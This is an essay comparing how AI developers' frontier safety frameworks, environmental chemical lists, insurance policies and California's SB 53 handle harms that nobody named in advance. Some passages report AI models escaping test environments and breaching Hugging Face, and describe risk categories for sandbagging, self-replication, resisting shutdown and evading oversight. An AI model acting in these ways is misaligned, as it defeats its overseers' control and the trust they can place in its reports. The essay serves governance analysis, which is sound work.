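# Writing safety commitments that still bind when new kinds of harm appear

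## What a safety commitment is made of, and how a new harm escapes it

A safety commitment states in writing what measures someone will take when a specified risk or event arises. An insurer makes one when it promises to pay for storm damage. A legislature imposes one when it orders factories to stop a discharge above a certain limit. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also been writing them, in documents called frontier safety frameworks. Each framework describes which severe risks the developer assesses and what it will do about them. Twelve developers had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR.

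People write safety commitments to address the harms they know about. When a new kind of harm appears, someone has to work out whether the wording covers it.

### Five parts

Suppose that an invented AI developer, Alder, publishes this:

> Before Alder releases a model to customers, it will test whether the model can help people break into computer systems. If the tests show that the model could enable a single attack causing more than $100 million in damage, Alder will withhold the model until it has safeguards that stop such attacks. Alder's safety committee decides whether a test result meets this threshold. Alder's board may amend this policy at any time and will publish each change.

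The scope sets which activities and harms the text covers, in this case models on their way to customers, and break-ins. The trigger is the fact or finding that makes the duty apply, here a test result pointing to one attack above $100 million. The duty is what Alder must then do, which is to withhold the model. The interpreter, here the safety committee, decides whether the words fit the facts. The amendment rule sets who may change the text and how.

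Much depends on the parts of a commitment other than the duty, which readers tend to look at first because the promise sounds strongest there. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the early step of setting scope and criteria determines which impacts get attention and how much risk counts as acceptable. A strict duty is also worth little if the amendment rule is loose. Alder's board could remove the threshold on Monday and release the model on Tuesday without breaking its policy, as long as it published the change.

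Real frameworks are often looser than Alder's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. The scores measure what the documents contain, which may differ from what the companies do. Most of the companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as large as pausing development, which lets them decline the duty. It was also unclear who had the final say, so readers can't identify the interpreter.

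### Four ways out

Suppose Alder's model is useless to hackers but draws some of its users into delusions. Alder's policy doesn't require it to act, however many users suffer, because the policy doesn't name that harm. The lists in real frameworks are short as well. METR found that the most common entries were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, while only two of the twelve companies, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA, listed manipulation. Some of these omissions are deliberate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy, a model's habit of flattering its user. It could cause psychological harm, but some definitions of safety leave it out to concentrate on specific hazards. There is a fair case for a short list, since a developer can test properly for three dangers but only superficially for thirty. The case would be stronger if developers also looked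 for harms they had missed, but Stelling and colleagues gave most of the twelve a score near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks.

Even when a commitment names a harm, its definition or severity threshold may fit a new case badly. If Alder's model helped a spy agency copy the medical records of a million people, anyone would call that a break-in, but few would put the damage at $100 million. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in the version METR quotes, has a similar gap. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis cycle with no human involved. A model that made a trained expert much faster at producing a known agent fits none of these descriptions.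 Microsoft's framework covers that case at its "medium" level.

A harm can also occur before a commitment applies. Alder promised to test before release to customers, so an accident during its own trials falls outside the scope. Sabin (2026) reported a harm of this kind in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*: OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and breached the AI company Hugging Face. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) looked for the same gap in four sets of rules on advanced AI. They found the largest in a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill directs evaluators to look for scheming and loss of control, which one would expect to be dangers when a developer uses a powerful model internally, but its enforcement provisions apply only once the developer releases the system externally.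 California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mention internal use but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The EU's AI Act probably covers internal use through the words "put into service" for "own use".

Kwon and Casper trace the gaps to product regulation, where development ends before deployment begins and duties attach when the product enters the market. AI developers do not work in that order. They may use a model internally for months, often giving it fewer safeguards than customers would get and permission to change the company's own code. However, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, examined existing legal frameworks and found that in most cases one could read "deploy" more broadly than public or commercial release. Whether a commitment covers a harm inside the laboratory may therefore depend as much on how people interpret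 it as on how it was drafted.

Finally, a harm can escape if it is spread over many incidents, because Alder's trigger counts each one separately. Suppose criminals use Alder's model for 4,000 break-ins at $50,000 each. The total is $200 million, twice the threshold, but no single attack comes close to it. Psychological harm, too, would tend to arrive one user at a time, so even if Alder added delusions to its list, they might never set off the trigger. A longer list also wouldn't cover a harm that starts in testing.

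### Words that reach too far

The opposite failure occurs when a commitment's wording plainly covers a harm that nobody has prepared for. An insulin pump contains a computer, so if Alder's tests showed that its model could disable thousands of pumps, the policy would require Alder to withhold the model until it had safeguards that stop such attacks. Alder might not know how to build them. It could then hold the model back indefinitely, break its promise, or take the tempting option of persuading its safety committee that a pump is not really a computer system.

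Insurers call their version of this problem "silent cover". The policy neither names nor excludes a harm, so the insurer may have to pay for something it usually never priced. The nearest case in AI is loss of control, in which a system acts outside human direction. Several frameworks name it, but Stelling and colleagues found the measures against it "vastly underdeveloped", with most companies describing open research directions instead of safeguards. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. Companies therefore presumably have a reason both to keep their commitments and to commit to less.

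### Why nobody can list everything

Writing a longer list of harms helps only up to a point. Economists have studied this limit in incomplete contracts, which are agreements that do not say what should happen in every situation the parties would have liked to cover. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) gives the three usual explanations for these gaps: a court may be unable to verify the relevant facts, the parties may fail to foresee or describe some situations, or they may foresee them and find it too expensive to write them all down.

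If the gaps are unavoidable, the parties could at least agree on a procedure for filling them. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, asked how much a built-in mechanism for revising the terms of trade could achieve. They found that only a narrow range of revisions will hold, because the two sides can always discard the contract and negotiate another.

Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, questioned whether failing to foresee events matters. People care about how things turn out for them, and physical details matter only because they affect that. Dekel et al. (1998) give the example of a driver choosing a route to work. The driver doesn't think of all the roadworks and ambulances that might be on the way, but this doesn't affect the choice if the driver has a good estimate of how long each route takes. Maskin and Tirole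 argued that parties can similarly write a contract about payoffs and fill in the physical details once they know them.

The difficulty is getting people to report honestly. Suppose a buyer and a seller agree today to trade something that neither can yet describe, at a price that rises with its eventual value to the buyer. Both will later know that value, but no court can check it, so the buyer is tempted to understate it. The proposed solution is a contract that lets the seller challenge the buyer's report. Say the true value is 100 and the buyer reports 60. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine and must then choose between taking nothing and buying the goods for 80. A buyer who really valued the goods at 60 would take nothing, but one who values them at 100 gains 20 by buying, which exposes the lie. If the buyer takes nothing, the challenge fails and the seller pays a fine twice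 as large. Sellers therefore challenge only buyers who lie, so buyers do better to tell the truth.

This result has two limits for someone drafting a safety commitment. It doesn't guarantee a perfect contract, because facts that a court cannot verify still cause trouble, and renegotiation can undermine it. The seller's double fine has to go to an outsider, because a buyer who stood to receive it would pretend to be honest in order to collect. But just before the seller pays the outsider, buyer and seller would both rather split the money. Segal, and separately Hart and Moore, published models in 1999 in which this kind of renegotiation, together with a vast number of possible situations, leaves the parties no better off than with no contract. Maskin replied that a randomised fine avoids the problem if the parties dislike risk.

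He concedes a more serious limit himself, that it "may well be too much to expect" that people can forecast their payoffs. In a safety commitment, the equivalent of a payoff contract would be a trigger set by the size of the harm, whatever its cause. Alder would promise to act on any use of its model that could cost $100 million, whether or not it involved a break-in. That promise would have covered more of the cases above. It would also require Alder to estimate the likelihood of harms that nobody has imagined, and AI developers have barely begun to state what level of risk they accept even for the harms on their lists. All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on that point in the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative thresholds.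 Unlike the buyer and seller, the people whom Alder's model might hurt never signed anything, and they have no way to challenge what Alder reports.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart also described the limits of lists, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and aeroplanes share only some of a car's features, and the word "vehicle" alone doesn't settle whether the rule covers them. Hart called this the open texture of rules. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks the example almost certainly came from a real dispute over a new kind of machine, the 1931 case of *McBoyle v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that a stolen aeroplane was not a "vehicle" under a federal theft statute.

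Hart's explanation rests on unsettled aims as well as vague language. Drafters don't know what will happen, so their own aims are partly unformed. Someone who bans vehicles to keep the park quiet has decided that quiet matters more than motorists. If a child then arrives with an electric toy car, the drafter has never weighed quiet against that, so the interpreter has no earlier decision to discover and somebody has to make a fresh choice. This seems a more fundamental problem than the economists' objections. Maskin and Tirole's parties know how much they will value each outcome, even when they cannot picture the events that lead to it, whereas Hart's drafter finds out what to value only when the case comes up. Drafters can fix the meaning of every word beforehand, but Hart wrote that this settles questions "in advance, but also in the dark".

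Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in a famous 1958 exchange, doubted that a rule's words alone could settle even the cases that seem plain. He imagined a group of patriots who wanted to mount a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial, and held that nobody could say whether the ban on vehicles kept it out without asking what the ban was for. Schauer thinks the words clearly cover the truck, since it is a vehicle, but he agrees that the case is difficult. In his view, the example has force only because the words give one answer and good sense another. He prefers Fuller's other case, in which a tired passenger nods off while waiting for a late train and so breaks a rule against sleeping in the station. Alder's insulin pumps raise the same difficulty, because the words cover them well enough but it is unclear whether anyone meant them to.

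### Who fills the gap

Somebody will have to make the choices that the drafters could not, and who that is depends on the kind of document.

| Document | Who writes it | Who enforces it | Who may amend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy | Usually the insurer | The policyholder, in court or arbitration if need be | Both parties, typically at yearly renewal |
| Environmental statute | The legislature | An agency and the courts | The legislature, with some details left to the agency |
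| Frontier safety framework | The AI developer | Mostly the developer | The developer |

An insurance policy has a price and usually lasts a year. If an insurer finds that a policy covers a harm it did not want to cover, it must still pay claims under that policy. At renewal, it can charge more or exclude the harm, and the customer can switch to another insurer.

Statutes are slower to change, and the people they bind cannot rewrite them. So legislatures sometimes deliberately set a general requirement, such as a "safe system" of work, and let an agency spell out what it means for each industry, as Hart describes. The agency may hold an inquiry first. Treaties are similar, except that the states that write them must also agree to any changes.

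In a frontier safety framework, one company holds nearly every role. This makes the framework the quickest of the three to extend to a new harm or cut back, since a board can add a paragraph in an afternoon. SB 53 changes enforcement by requiring large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, but the company still chooses the wording. All twelve frameworks in METR's survey provide for updates. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that when a company publishes neither a change log nor its reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a change is a sensible adaptation or a weakening of the commitment.

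## Lists of named harms and the tests for adding to them

The simplest way to write a safety commitment is to list every harm it covers. Home insurers have long sold policies like this, called named-peril policies. They list the causes of damage that the insurer will pay for, such as fire, hail and theft, and the owner bears any other loss. The owner also has to show that a listed peril caused the damage. Under an "all-risks" policy, the insurer pays unless it can show that an exclusion applies.

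Closed lists are popular with insurers because named harms are easier to price. An insurer with decades of fire claims can estimate what fire will cost next year and charge for it, and customers who accept a shorter list usually pay less. Regulators and AI developers like closed lists because it is possible to design a test for a named harm. A laboratory, for example, can test a water sample for lead but has no test for "anything dangerous".

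Lists of named harms work less well when a new kind of harm appears. After Mount St Helens erupted in 1980, American homeowners and insurers argued over whether existing words such as "explosion" covered the damage. Standard forms now list volcanic eruption as a separate peril. Insurers can make such additions fairly easily because policies are renewed every year, although lists of diseases in business policies caused much more difficulty in 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic.

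Public lists have no yearly renewal, so to add a new harm, someone has to propose it, show that it passes a stated test and get a decision from whoever controls the list. Environmental law has used such tests for decades, and its record gives some idea of how long they take and what delays them.

### Eight air pollutants in twenty years

Section 112 of the US Clean Air Act of 1970 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants. After listing a pollutant, the EPA had 180 days to propose an emission standard and another 180 days to finalize it. The standard had to protect public health with "an ample margin of safety".

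Over the next twenty years, the EPA listed eight pollutants, among them asbestos, mercury, benzene and vinyl chloride, and set standards for seven of them. It could have listed many other toxic chemicals, but many of them cause cancer, and if a carcinogen has no known safe dose, an ample margin of safety could mean no emissions at all. Listing a common industrial chemical might therefore have committed the EPA to closing factories within a year or so, and it was much easier to keep studying the chemical than to list it.

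In 1990, Congress stopped waiting for the EPA to list pollutants and wrote 189 of them into the statute. It also made the consequences of listing less drastic. The EPA would first require factories to match what the best-controlled plants already achieved, and would deal with any remaining risk later.

The 1990 law also let anyone petition to add a pollutant. The petitioner must show that the substance is known to harm people or the environment, or "may reasonably be anticipated" to do so. The EPA has 18 months to answer a complete petition. The first substance added this way was 1-bromopropane, a solvent used to degrease metal and dry-clean clothes. A trade association petitioned in October 2010, and New York State did the same a year later. The EPA granted the petitions in June 2020 and added the solvent in January 2022, more than eleven years after the first request.

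The trade association represented makers of older chlorinated solvents, several of which were already on the list and competed with 1-bromopropane. So a commercial rival started the first addition in three decades. The episode also shows a side effect of closed lists. They give industry a reason to switch to unlisted chemicals, which may have been studied less carefully.

### The drinking water list

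In 1986, Congress ordered the EPA to regulate 83 drinking water contaminants and then 25 more every three years, whether or not that many warranted regulation. The EPA could not keep up, and in 1996 Congress replaced the quota with a procedure under the Safe Drinking Water Act.

Every five years, the EPA publishes a list of contaminants that it does not regulate but thinks it might need to. It can order water utilities to monitor for up to 30 unregulated contaminants in each five-year cycle, which gives it data on how common they are. It must then decide, for at least five contaminants on the list, whether to regulate each one. To regulate one, it has to find that the contaminant may harm health, that it occurs or probably will occur in public water systems often enough and at high enough levels to matter, and that regulation offers a "meaningful opportunity" to reduce the risk. The head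 of the EPA alone judges the last of these. Once the EPA decides to regulate a contaminant, it has 24 months to propose a limit and another 18 to make it final, with a possible nine-month extension.

The EPA's first list of candidate contaminants for regulation in drinking water, in 1998, had 60 entries, and its third, in 2009, had 116. In the four regular rounds of decisions up to March 2021, the agency decided to regulate two contaminants and not to regulate 30. It also decided separately, in 2011, to regulate perchlorate. Many of the refusals were probably right, since some candidates turned out to be rare in drinking water. But a procedure that selects three contaminants for regulation in more than two decades offers little protection against new ones.

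Perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel and fireworks that can interfere with the thyroid, was on the 1998 candidate list. The EPA proposed not to regulate it in 2008, then decided in 2011 to regulate it. The agency missed its deadline, an environmental group sued, and in 2019 the agency proposed a limit. In 2020, it withdrew the decision to regulate, saying that newer data showed a smaller problem. A federal appeals court held in 2023 that the EPA had no power to withdraw the decision, because under the statute the agency "shall" regulate once it has made the finding. The EPA proposed a limit again in January 2026, nearly 28 years after the first list, under a court-approved schedule that runs to May 2027. Massachusetts and California had set their own limits by 2007.

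The procedure was only slightly faster for PFAS, a large family of long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in non-stick and waterproof products. The EPA added two of them, PFOA and PFOS, to the candidate list in 2009, had utilities test for them from 2013 to 2015, decided to regulate them in 2021 and set limits of four parts per trillion in April 2024. The same rule set limits for three other PFAS and for mixtures of four. To save time, the EPA had announced its preliminary decision to regulate these extra chemicals when it proposed the limits for them.

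The EPA itself later used that shortcut to challenge part of the rule. In May 2025, under a new administration, it said that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but planned to give utilities until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet them. It planned to rescind the other limits. That September, it asked the appeals court to strike those limits down, arguing that the agency had broken the law by starting the second step before finishing the first. The case was still before the court in early 2026. The Act forbids the EPA to weaken the health protection of an existing standard when revising it, which may explain why the agency chose to argue that these limits had never been valid.

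### Persistence, spread and a way round the numbers

The list in the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on persistent organic pollutants, has grown more steadily. It started in 2004 with twelve substances, including DDT and dioxins. The treaty's members added nine more in 2009, and by 2025 the total was 37.

Any member state can propose a chemical. A committee of 31 government-appointed experts then screens it against the criteria in Annex D of the treaty. Besides identifying the chemical, the proposal has to give evidence on four points:

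- **Persistence.** The chemical's half-life is more than two months in water, or more than six months in soil or sediment.
- **Bioaccumulation.** Its concentration in aquatic animals is more than 5,000 times that in the surrounding water. If nobody has measured this, a standard laboratory measure of how readily it dissolves in fat can stand in.
- **Long-range transport.** People have found it at worrying levels far from any source, or its properties suggest that it can get there, such as a half-life of more than two days in air.
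- **Adverse effects.** There is evidence of harm to people or the environment, or toxicity data pointing to it.

When a chemical passes screening, the committee prepares a risk profile to assess whether the chemical's spread is likely to cause enough harm to justify global action. Under the treaty, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal at this stage. Next, the committee looks at the costs of controls and the available substitutes, and makes a recommendation. Member states make the final decision at a conference held every two years. They normally act by consensus but can vote, as they did in 2015 when India objected to listing the pesticide pentachlorophenol.

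The best feature of Annex D is that most of its numerical thresholds have an alternative. The usual test for bioaccumulation assumes that a chemical builds up in fat, but PFOS binds to proteins in the blood and liver. Its concentration in fish was only about 3,000 times that in water, so a strict reading of the 5,000 threshold would have kept it off the list. But the annex also accepts other evidence of concern, and researchers had found PFOS building up in polar bears and other predators. Sweden proposed it in 2005, and the members listed it in 2009.

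The treaty's drafters did not foresee every way a chemical might travel, either. UV-328, an additive that protects plastics from sunlight, can reach remote places inside drifting plastic waste. The committee accepted this as evidence of long-range transport, and the members listed UV-328 in 2023, three years after Switzerland proposed it.

Flexible criteria don't guarantee speed. Short-chain chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals used in metalworking and plastics, took from 2006 to 2017 to be listed under the Stockholm Convention, mostly because the committee could not agree on the risk profile. Listing a chemical can also restrict it less than it appears to, because members may write in exemptions, as they did generously for PFOS, and some states are bound by a new entry only if they opt in. The United States never ratified the treaty. Even a flexible committee can admit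 only persistent, mobile organic chemicals like the original twelve.

Article 57 of REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, defines "substances of very high concern". Points (a) to (e) cover substances that cause cancer, genetic mutations or reproductive damage, and those that persist and accumulate to a specified degree. Point (f) adds substances for which there is scientific evidence of probable serious effects that give rise to an "equivalent level of concern". The authorities identify these case by case. Point (f) gives hormone disruptors as an example but is not limited to them.

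In 2019, the Netherlands used point (f) against GenX, a chemical that industry had adopted to replace PFOA. GenX persists in the environment but does not build up in animals enough to meet the ordinary test. However, it moves easily through water and is hard to remove from it, so people may go on drinking it. The EU's chemicals agency put it on the list of substances of very high concern within months. Its maker, Chemours, sued and lost in 2022, then lost its appeal in 2023.

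This is close to a catch-all clause, but a proposer still needs evidence about a particular substance and has to compare its effects with those of substances already covered. It also helps that the first consequences are mild. Companies must tell customers that a product contains the substance, but they need permission to use it only after a separate decision.

| Harm and list | First formal step | Result | Time taken |
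|---|---|---|---|
| 1-bromopropane, US air pollutants | Petition, October 2010 | Added to list, January 2022 | 11 years |
| Perchlorate, US drinking water | Candidate list, March 1998 | Limit proposed again, January 2026 | Nearly 28 years without a final limit |
| PFOA and PFOS, US drinking water | Candidate list, October 2009 | Final limits, April 2024 | 14½ years |
| PFOS, Stockholm Convention | Proposal, 2005 | Added to list, May 2009 | About 4 years |
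| Chlorinated paraffins, Stockholm Convention | Proposal, 2006 | Added to list, 2017 | About 11 years |
| GenX, REACH | Proposal, 2019 | Added to list, July 2019 | Months |

The times are not strictly comparable, because setting a numerical limit for drinking water requires far more work than adding an entry to the REACH list. But listing tends to go faster when it doesn't immediately trigger the most expensive duty. A list meant to keep up with new harms should therefore probably have a lower tier, where a harm can get attention before anyone has settled what to do about it.

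### OpenAI's two lists

AI developers can move much faster than the EPA because they need nobody's permission to amend their frameworks. OpenAI (2023) listed four risk categories in its first Preparedness Framework: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It graded each from low to critical and promised to deploy only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place.

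The company described this list as "almost certainly not exhaustive", so it promised a separate workstream on "unknown unknowns". This workstream would continually look for new categories of catastrophic risk, partly by following research and watching how people misused the company's models. The framework did not specify what evidence was needed to add a category.

Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), supplied a test. OpenAI now makes a capability a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

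- **Plausible:** one can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- **Net new:** people could not already bring about the outcome, at that scale or cost or with that type of attacker, using tools from before frontier AI. OpenAI suggests 2021 as the baseline.
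- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

Three categories passed the tests: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each, OpenAI sets thresholds and must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that crosses one.

OpenAI also created a lower tier of five Research Categories. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction. Autonomous replication covers models that can survive, copy themselves and resist shutdown. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in tests. The other two are undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capabilities. OpenAI promises to study the threats in these areas, work on ways to measure them, and publish summaries where feasible. Some categories have further consequences. For instance, if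 a model has reached a high level in a Tracked Category and also shows long-range autonomy, OpenAI proposes a report on safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.

The lower tier improves on the 2023 list for the reason the environmental cases suggest. OpenAI can add a poorly understood danger to this tier without having to stop a release. Unlike the EPA, though, OpenAI has no deadline for deciding whether to move a danger to the upper tier, and outsiders have no right to petition. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides.

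### What "measurable" and "net new" keep out

Requiring harms to be measurable before they are listed seems likely to exclude the ones people understand least. The way OpenAI categorizes harms mostly supports this. The company says that some Research Categories need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously, and that its accounts of how long-range autonomy and autonomous replication would cause harm are "not yet sufficiently mature".

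Sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities, is an awkward case for such a test. It spoils the measurements for every other category, so it matters more when it is harder to measure. OpenAI recognises this to some extent. If it finds sandbagging, it proposes either to find a testing method that gets round it or to assume a cautious upper bound on the model's abilities. This is a sensible way to write a duty around something nobody can measure well, and it could work for other categories too.

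OpenAI put nuclear weapons in the lower tier for a different reason. Governments understand them very well, but much of the knowledge is secret, and OpenAI says it can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. "Measurable" therefore means measurable by OpenAI, and a developer that spent more on testing or had better access to government experts would end up with a longer list.

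The "net new" criterion excludes fewer harms than its name suggests. Almost any old crime could qualify if AI made it much cheaper or put it within reach of less skilled people, because the criterion compares scale, cost and type of attacker. The fixed 2021 baseline is also useful, because if OpenAI compared each model only with last year's models, a danger could grow indefinitely without any single release looking new. OpenAI does not give lack of novelty as a reason for any of its Research Categories. The criterion would be harder to apply to a harm that existed before AI and grew gradually, such as loneliness or delusion, because showing a change would require good figures from 2021. The requirement for thousands of deaths or grave injuries would probably exclude many such harms first.

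In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected to the whole approach, arguing that a developer that defends only against dangers it can describe in detail is bound to miss some, especially as models become more autonomous. The post also criticises OpenAI for dropping the words "unknown unknowns". It argues that under the old framework OpenAI treated these as a threat in their own right, but under the new one it waits until they are known and then revises the list.

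This criticism is partly unfair. The 2023 framework set no threshold for unknown risks and did not restrict any model because of them, so even then OpenAI would have had to identify a danger before acting. But OpenAI did give up an explicit promise to keep searching for unknown risks, and that seems a bad trade for five criteria that apply only once someone has found a candidate risk.

Events in 2026 made the complaint about autonomy look stronger. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI decided to rewrite the framework after concluding that its then unreleased Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity, and after another unreleased model escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hacking was a Tracked Category at the time, but acting without human direction and undermining safeguards were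 only Research Categories.

A better list probably wouldn't have prevented the breach. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI had named hacking as a danger but misjudged how close it was. Its new monitoring, which uses about 20% extra computing, applies to all reinforcement learning on models above a certain general level of capability, so no one has to identify a particular threat first.

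### Why persuasion left the list

On paper, the 2023 framework treated persuasion as seriously as biological weapons. A model reached the high level if its content was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and the critical level if it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's categories and did not make it a Research Category.

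OpenAI gave several reasons. It said that many of the challenges need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its work on standards and state laws for tracing where AI content comes from. It already prohibited the use of its products for political manipulation. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it added that it would rely on restrictions on campaigning and lobbying and on investigations of misuse, including influence operations. Finally, it said that persuasion did not fit the new criteria, but did not specify which one it failed.

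Persuasion may well have failed the test for severity. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, grave injuries and dollars, and a propaganda campaign that swung an election might produce few of any of them. thezvi thought the only technical explanation for leaving persuasion out was the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable, because society can in principle correct false beliefs later. thezvi sees some sense in leaving out harms that people can repair as they go, but argues that harm from persuasion may not stay repairable. A very persuasive model might persuade people not to fix the problem, or even that the model isn't very persuasive.

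Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, collected other reactions. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings, said OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion could be far more dangerous to children or people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would downgrade risks just as their models approached them. An anonymous safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change, saying usage rules were a reasonable way to handle persuasion because it is vaguer than a chemical or cyber attack and hard to evaluate before release.

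The anonymous researcher has a point, since a test in which a chatbot argues with a few hundred volunteers may reveal little about what a government could do with a million accounts. But the Research Categories are meant for risks that are hard to measure, and OpenAI's explanation gives no clear reason why persuasion could not have gone there with sandbagging and the rest. Putting it there would have required some research and an occasional public summary from the company.

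OpenAI later returned to the topic because of outside law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes harmful manipulation among the risks that its signatories must assess. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet the EU code and Californian law, lists manipulation beside cyber offence, loss of control and weapons. The framework sets capability tiers for the other three risks but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May of that year and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks. The company therefore has two official lists, and only the one in the *Frontier Governance Framework* includes persuasion.

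### Google DeepMind adds what OpenAI removed

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The company's original framework (Google DeepMind, 2024) had covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research.

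Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, includes a level for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in identified high-stakes contexts, reasonably resulting in additional harm "at severe scale". The framework calls this level exploratory and acknowledges that research on the risk is at an early stage. If a model reaches the level, the company must still assess the remaining risk and write a safety case, a structured argument that the safeguards are sufficient, before a full external release.

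A company spokesperson told Axios that Google DeepMind had built new tests for manipulation, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). This suggests that whether a harm can be measured depends partly on whether a developer decides to try, though it doesn't show that the tests are any good. That dependence weakens the case for requiring a harm to be measurable before it is added to the list.

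The definition gives the company a lot of discretion because it doesn't say which contexts count as high-stakes or how much harm is severe. Google DeepMind also recommends fairly modest security for such models, reasoning that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself. This is similar to OpenAI's argument, but Google DeepMind used it to choose the level of protection and kept the risk on the list.

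In April 2026, version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which sit below the critical ones and are meant to catch "significant" rather than "severe" harm. (OpenAI's similarly named Tracked Categories are its upper tier.) There are two so far, one for weaker help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and one for stealth and situational awareness. The second applies when a model understands its surroundings and evades basic oversight well enough that Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control.

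The second level handles uncertainty in a useful way because the company has to act if it cannot exclude the danger, whereas OpenAI asks whether it can measure a danger before making it a Tracked Category. The company must then assess the risk periodically, including the risk from internal use, and add safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. A model that reaches no level still counts as an acceptable risk, so much depends on where the levels are set.

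*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review from the research organisation GovAI, welcomed the lower levels because they start the process before a risk becomes severe, but found them vague. The two weapons levels differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which the framework does not explain in practical terms, and it is unclear what tests would show that a model had reached the level for stealth. Manipulation has no lower level yet, so a model that manipulated people on a significant but not severe scale would trigger nothing under the framework.

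### California's definition

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, combines a closed list of harms with a numerical threshold. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* notes that the harm must come from a single incident. This threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, which is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

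An incident must meet the numerical threshold and also involve one of the pathways that the Act names. The model might give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it might evade the control of its developer or user. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the threshold and the pathways as separate items, which could wrongly suggest that any one of them is enough.

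The Act's definition excludes some serious harms. Suppose a gang closely directs a model throughout an attack that shuts down a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The attack would not fit the cyber pathway, which requires the absence of meaningful human oversight. No pathway covers political manipulation, however much damage it does. The definition also would not cover a chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over a year, because no single incident would reach the threshold even if one of the pathways applied.

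A pure damage threshold would have covered the hospital attack. Legislators had some reason not to use one, since almost any widely used technology contributes to large losses somewhere, and developers can tell from the pathways what to test for. REACH addresses the same problem with a clause for harms of equivalent concern, and California could have added one too.

The Act provides for regular review of some definitions, but not of this list. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year from January 2027 whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", which determine who has to comply. The department has no such duty for "catastrophic risk". An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General change definitions by regulation, but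 legislators removed that power, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly. Adding a fourth pathway would therefore take another act of the legislature.

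## Catch-all clauses

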